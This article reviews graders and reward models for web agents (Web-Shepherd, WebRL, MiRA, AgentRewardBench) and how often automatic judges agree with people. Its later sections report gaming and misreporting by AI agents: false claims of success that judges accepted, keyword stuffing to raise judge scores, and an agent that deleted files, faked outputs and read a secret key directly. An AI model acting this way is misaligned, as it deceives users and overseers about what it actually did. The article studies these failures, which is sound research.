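With the larger grader, GPT-4o-mini completed 57 tasks instead of 39, so the grader had learned something useful about the actions themselves. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini used the grader's written feedback to revise its actions and completed 27.9 per cent of tasks.

Neither experiment trained the agent, so the agent could not learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not use Web-Shepherd as a reward for reinforcement learning because of the computation it would need, and left that to later work.

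Using the score as a reward at every step would bring back the problem of the agent that stood in the doorway. A finished item stays marked "Yes" for the rest of the task, so once two of three items are done, every later action scores at least 0.67 and the agent gains by delaying the last item. The finished items don't affect the choice between candidates, because they add the same 0.67 to each candidate's score.

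### Judging only the finished episode

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a grader to train the agent, but only to judge complete episodes. The grader is a language model that reads the instruction, the list of actions and the code of the final page. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the grader gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO", and 0 otherwise. Qi and colleagues trained the grader on recorded attempts that the benchmark's checking code had labelled. It agreed with that code on 80.8 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 71 to 73 per cent for graders based on GPT-4.

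One verdict doesn't show which of the agent's actions were good. WebRL therefore also trains a value network V, which predicts from the current page and earlier actions how likely the agent is to succeed. The credit for the action at step t, called its advantage, is

A_t = 0.5 [r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + 0.5 [r_T − V(s_t)].

The first bracket measures how much the action changed the prediction. The second compares the final reward r_T with the prediction before the action. Every reward before the last step is zero.

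With this method, Llama 3.1 8B completed 42.4 per cent of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 20.6 per cent after imitation learning alone. The grader accounts for only part of the improvement, because WebRL also turned failed tasks into new ones of suitable difficulty, and success was much lower without these new tasks.

### One instruction under both schemes

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle in a shop and add it to the basket. The checklist might have three items: search for kettles, identify the cheapest, and add it to the basket. The table treats the labels as certain and uses made-up values for V.

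| Action | Checklist labels | Checklist score | V before the action | WebRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "kettle" | Yes, No, No | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Sort by price | Yes, In Progress, No | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Open the cheapest kettle | Yes, Yes, No | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Click "add to basket" | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

For the first action, the advantage is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.40. The checklist scores are available during the task, but the advantages can't be computed until the final verdict.

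Now suppose the agent skips the sorting and adds the first kettle on the page, which is not the cheapest. If WebRL's grader detects the error, the final reward is 0. Suppose also that V rises from 0.3 to 0.4 after the search and falls to 0.1 when the agent opens the wrong kettle. The search then has an advantage of −0.10, and opening the wrong kettle has an advantage of −0.35. The mistake gets most of the blame, but the search gets some too, even though it was correct. The value network needs training on many episodes before its estimates divide the blame even this well.

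If the agent puts the wrong kettle in the basket, a strict checklist grader would keep the score at 0.33. A lenient one might mark the last item as done and give 0.67, the kind of partial credit that Huang and colleagues found harmful.

The final page may not contain enough information for WebRL's grader. For example, a basket shows the price of the chosen kettle but not the prices of the others, so the grader has to infer from the list of actions that the agent sorted the kettles. A step-by-step grader can look at the prices while the agent is choosing.

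### Training on step-level rewards

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent with rewards for subgoals. Their method, MiRA, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the subgoals and check which ones the agent has completed. Each step of a successful attempt then gets a progress label, which rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next. In the kettle example, the subgoals are complete after steps 1, 3 and 4, so the label at step 2 is halfway between 1/3 and 2/3.

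A network learns to predict this label, and its prediction P serves as a potential. The reward is

r' = r + α [P(s_{t+1}) − P(s_t)],

where α sets the weight of the extra reward and r is the verdict of WebRL's grader on the finished episode. As in PixL2R, the formula does not set the potential to zero at the end, so a failed attempt that stops at P = 0.67 keeps its gains.

Wang and colleagues contrast their explicit milestones with the noisy scores of learned graders. But a language model writes and checks the milestones, and their results show some noise too. Agents that completed every milestone succeeded at the task only 79 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of successful attempts missed at least one milestone. The share of milestones completed was a better guide, ranking a random success above a random failure 84 per cent of the time.

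With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, MiRA completed 43.0 per cent of WebArena-Lite tasks, WebRL 35.1 per cent and imitation learning 30.9 per cent. MiRA's lead over WebRL was 13 tasks (71 to 58), which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro check its own progress against subgoals while it worked, which raised its success rate from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent. That experiment involved no training, so it did not test subgoals as rewards.

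*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with a method closer to Web-Shepherd's. A grader takes the instruction, the action history and the proposed action, and gives a reward of 1 or 0, whereas earlier step-level rewards often required the agent to match an expert's action. The agent can therefore learn from situations that no expert recorded, including those in failed attempts. GRPO then compares several proposed actions from the same situation, so any credit they all share for earlier progress cancels out.

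*PRO-CUA* argues that a noisy grader does less harm when its scores are used to train an agent than when they are used to choose its actions. Training averages over many scores, whereas a single wrong score can decide which action the agent takes. Averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones, such as always accepting a useless click.

*OpAgent* (2026) scores steps with a decision tree of fixed rules, alongside a verdict on the whole episode. The rules check whether each step worked as an operation on the page. This gives the agent less opportunity to exploit a language model's preferences, but a step can pass the rules without following the instruction, for example by opening the page for the wrong kettle.

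*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, an earlier system for agents that search for information. After an episode ends, a frozen language model scores each step using the whole record and the correct answer, so it can recognise when an early search proved useful later. Web-Shepherd scores each action before the agent takes it, so it cannot take later results into account. One of its common errors is giving a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the needed information.

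Agents can improve on these tasks without step-level rewards. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used only a reward for final success. *WebGym* (2026) describes an agent that learned only from its successful attempts and improved from 26.2 to 42.9 per cent on new tasks.

### How often automatic judges agree with people

Graders need to be checked against human judgement, whether they score steps or whole episodes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four language-model agents on five benchmarks. Six experts judged whether each attempt had succeeded. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3 per cent of the time.

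Lù and colleagues then tested 12 automatic judges and the benchmarks' own checking code. Some of the results were:

| Evaluator | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own code | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o with the accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with the accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav, a judge that reads summaries of page changes | 52.5 | 82.4 |

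No language-model judge had a precision above 70 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of the attempts that each judge accepted were failures. (The paper describes this as 30 per cent of all attempts, which would be a different figure.) The results are weak evidence about newer models because the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

The checking code erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 44 per cent of the successes, often for harmless differences in wording. When a user asked for the nearest national park to a city, the code accepted "Acadia National Park" but not a full sentence with the same answer. For the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, the experts counted 42.3 per cent of attempts as successes, the GPT-4o judge 50.0 per cent and the code 25.6 per cent.

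This complicates the results for WebRL, whose grader was trained on labels produced by code that checked the agent's work, and may reproduce some of that code's false negatives. The effect was probably limited, because WebArena-Lite corrects some of the code's errors, and the grader agreed with human labels 79.4 per cent of the time, nearly as often as it agreed with the code.

Judges were particularly poor at noticing side effects, such as extra products in the basket. When GPT-4o-mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7 per cent of the time. More information did not always help, as GPT-4o-mini's precision on success fell from 64.5 per cent with a screenshot alone to 62.1 per cent when the accessibility tree was added.

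Many false positives occurred because the judge accepted the agent's false account of what it had done. In one task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful. Another agent opened the second product in the first row of a page instead of the second row, but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the description.

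Judges also missed parts of the instruction. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. This mistake would matter less in the kettle task, where the user only asked the agent to put the kettle in the basket.

### Agents that satisfy the grader

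The agents in Lù and colleagues' study were not learning from the judge, so their false claims were ordinary mistakes. Training would have reinforced those claims if the judge's verdict had been the reward. Web-Shepherd has the same risk because its input includes the agent's stated reason, so an agent could learn to write more convincing reasons without choosing better actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that step-level rewards for reasoning can teach a model to "sound correct while becoming less reliable".

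Kim and colleagues looked for signs of this weakness. In the experiment with five candidates, tasks were more likely to succeed when Web-Shepherd's final score was high compared with its earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores had no clear relationship to success. This suggests that Web-Shepherd would be harder to exploit, but no agent was training on its scores.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise its score from a judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. This raised the scores without adding any meaning. The task wasn't web navigation, but a checklist might lead to the same kind of specification gaming.

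The developers of the judge in that study adjusted it on 15 software repositories until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time, but agreement fell to 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54.

An agent can also make a task look finished by changing the files that a grader will inspect. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent, trained by reinforcement learning to use a command line, that had to extract figures from financial documents. It accidentally deleted the documents, created empty files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. It reasoned that the test would probably check only the final state. In another task, it read a secret key directly instead of working it out, and called its solution cheating. Both attempts scored 0, so the benchmark's checks caught them. A judge that looked only for files with the right names might have accepted the first.

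These were the only two clear cases found in a light check, which was not enough to estimate the overall frequency. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted easy-to-find shortcuts of this kind in machine-learning tasks and measured how often agents took them. Averaged over seven models, agents improved their score illegitimately in 57.1 per cent of runs, with rates for individual models from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent. Two language models classified the runs, so these figures depend on automatic judges too.
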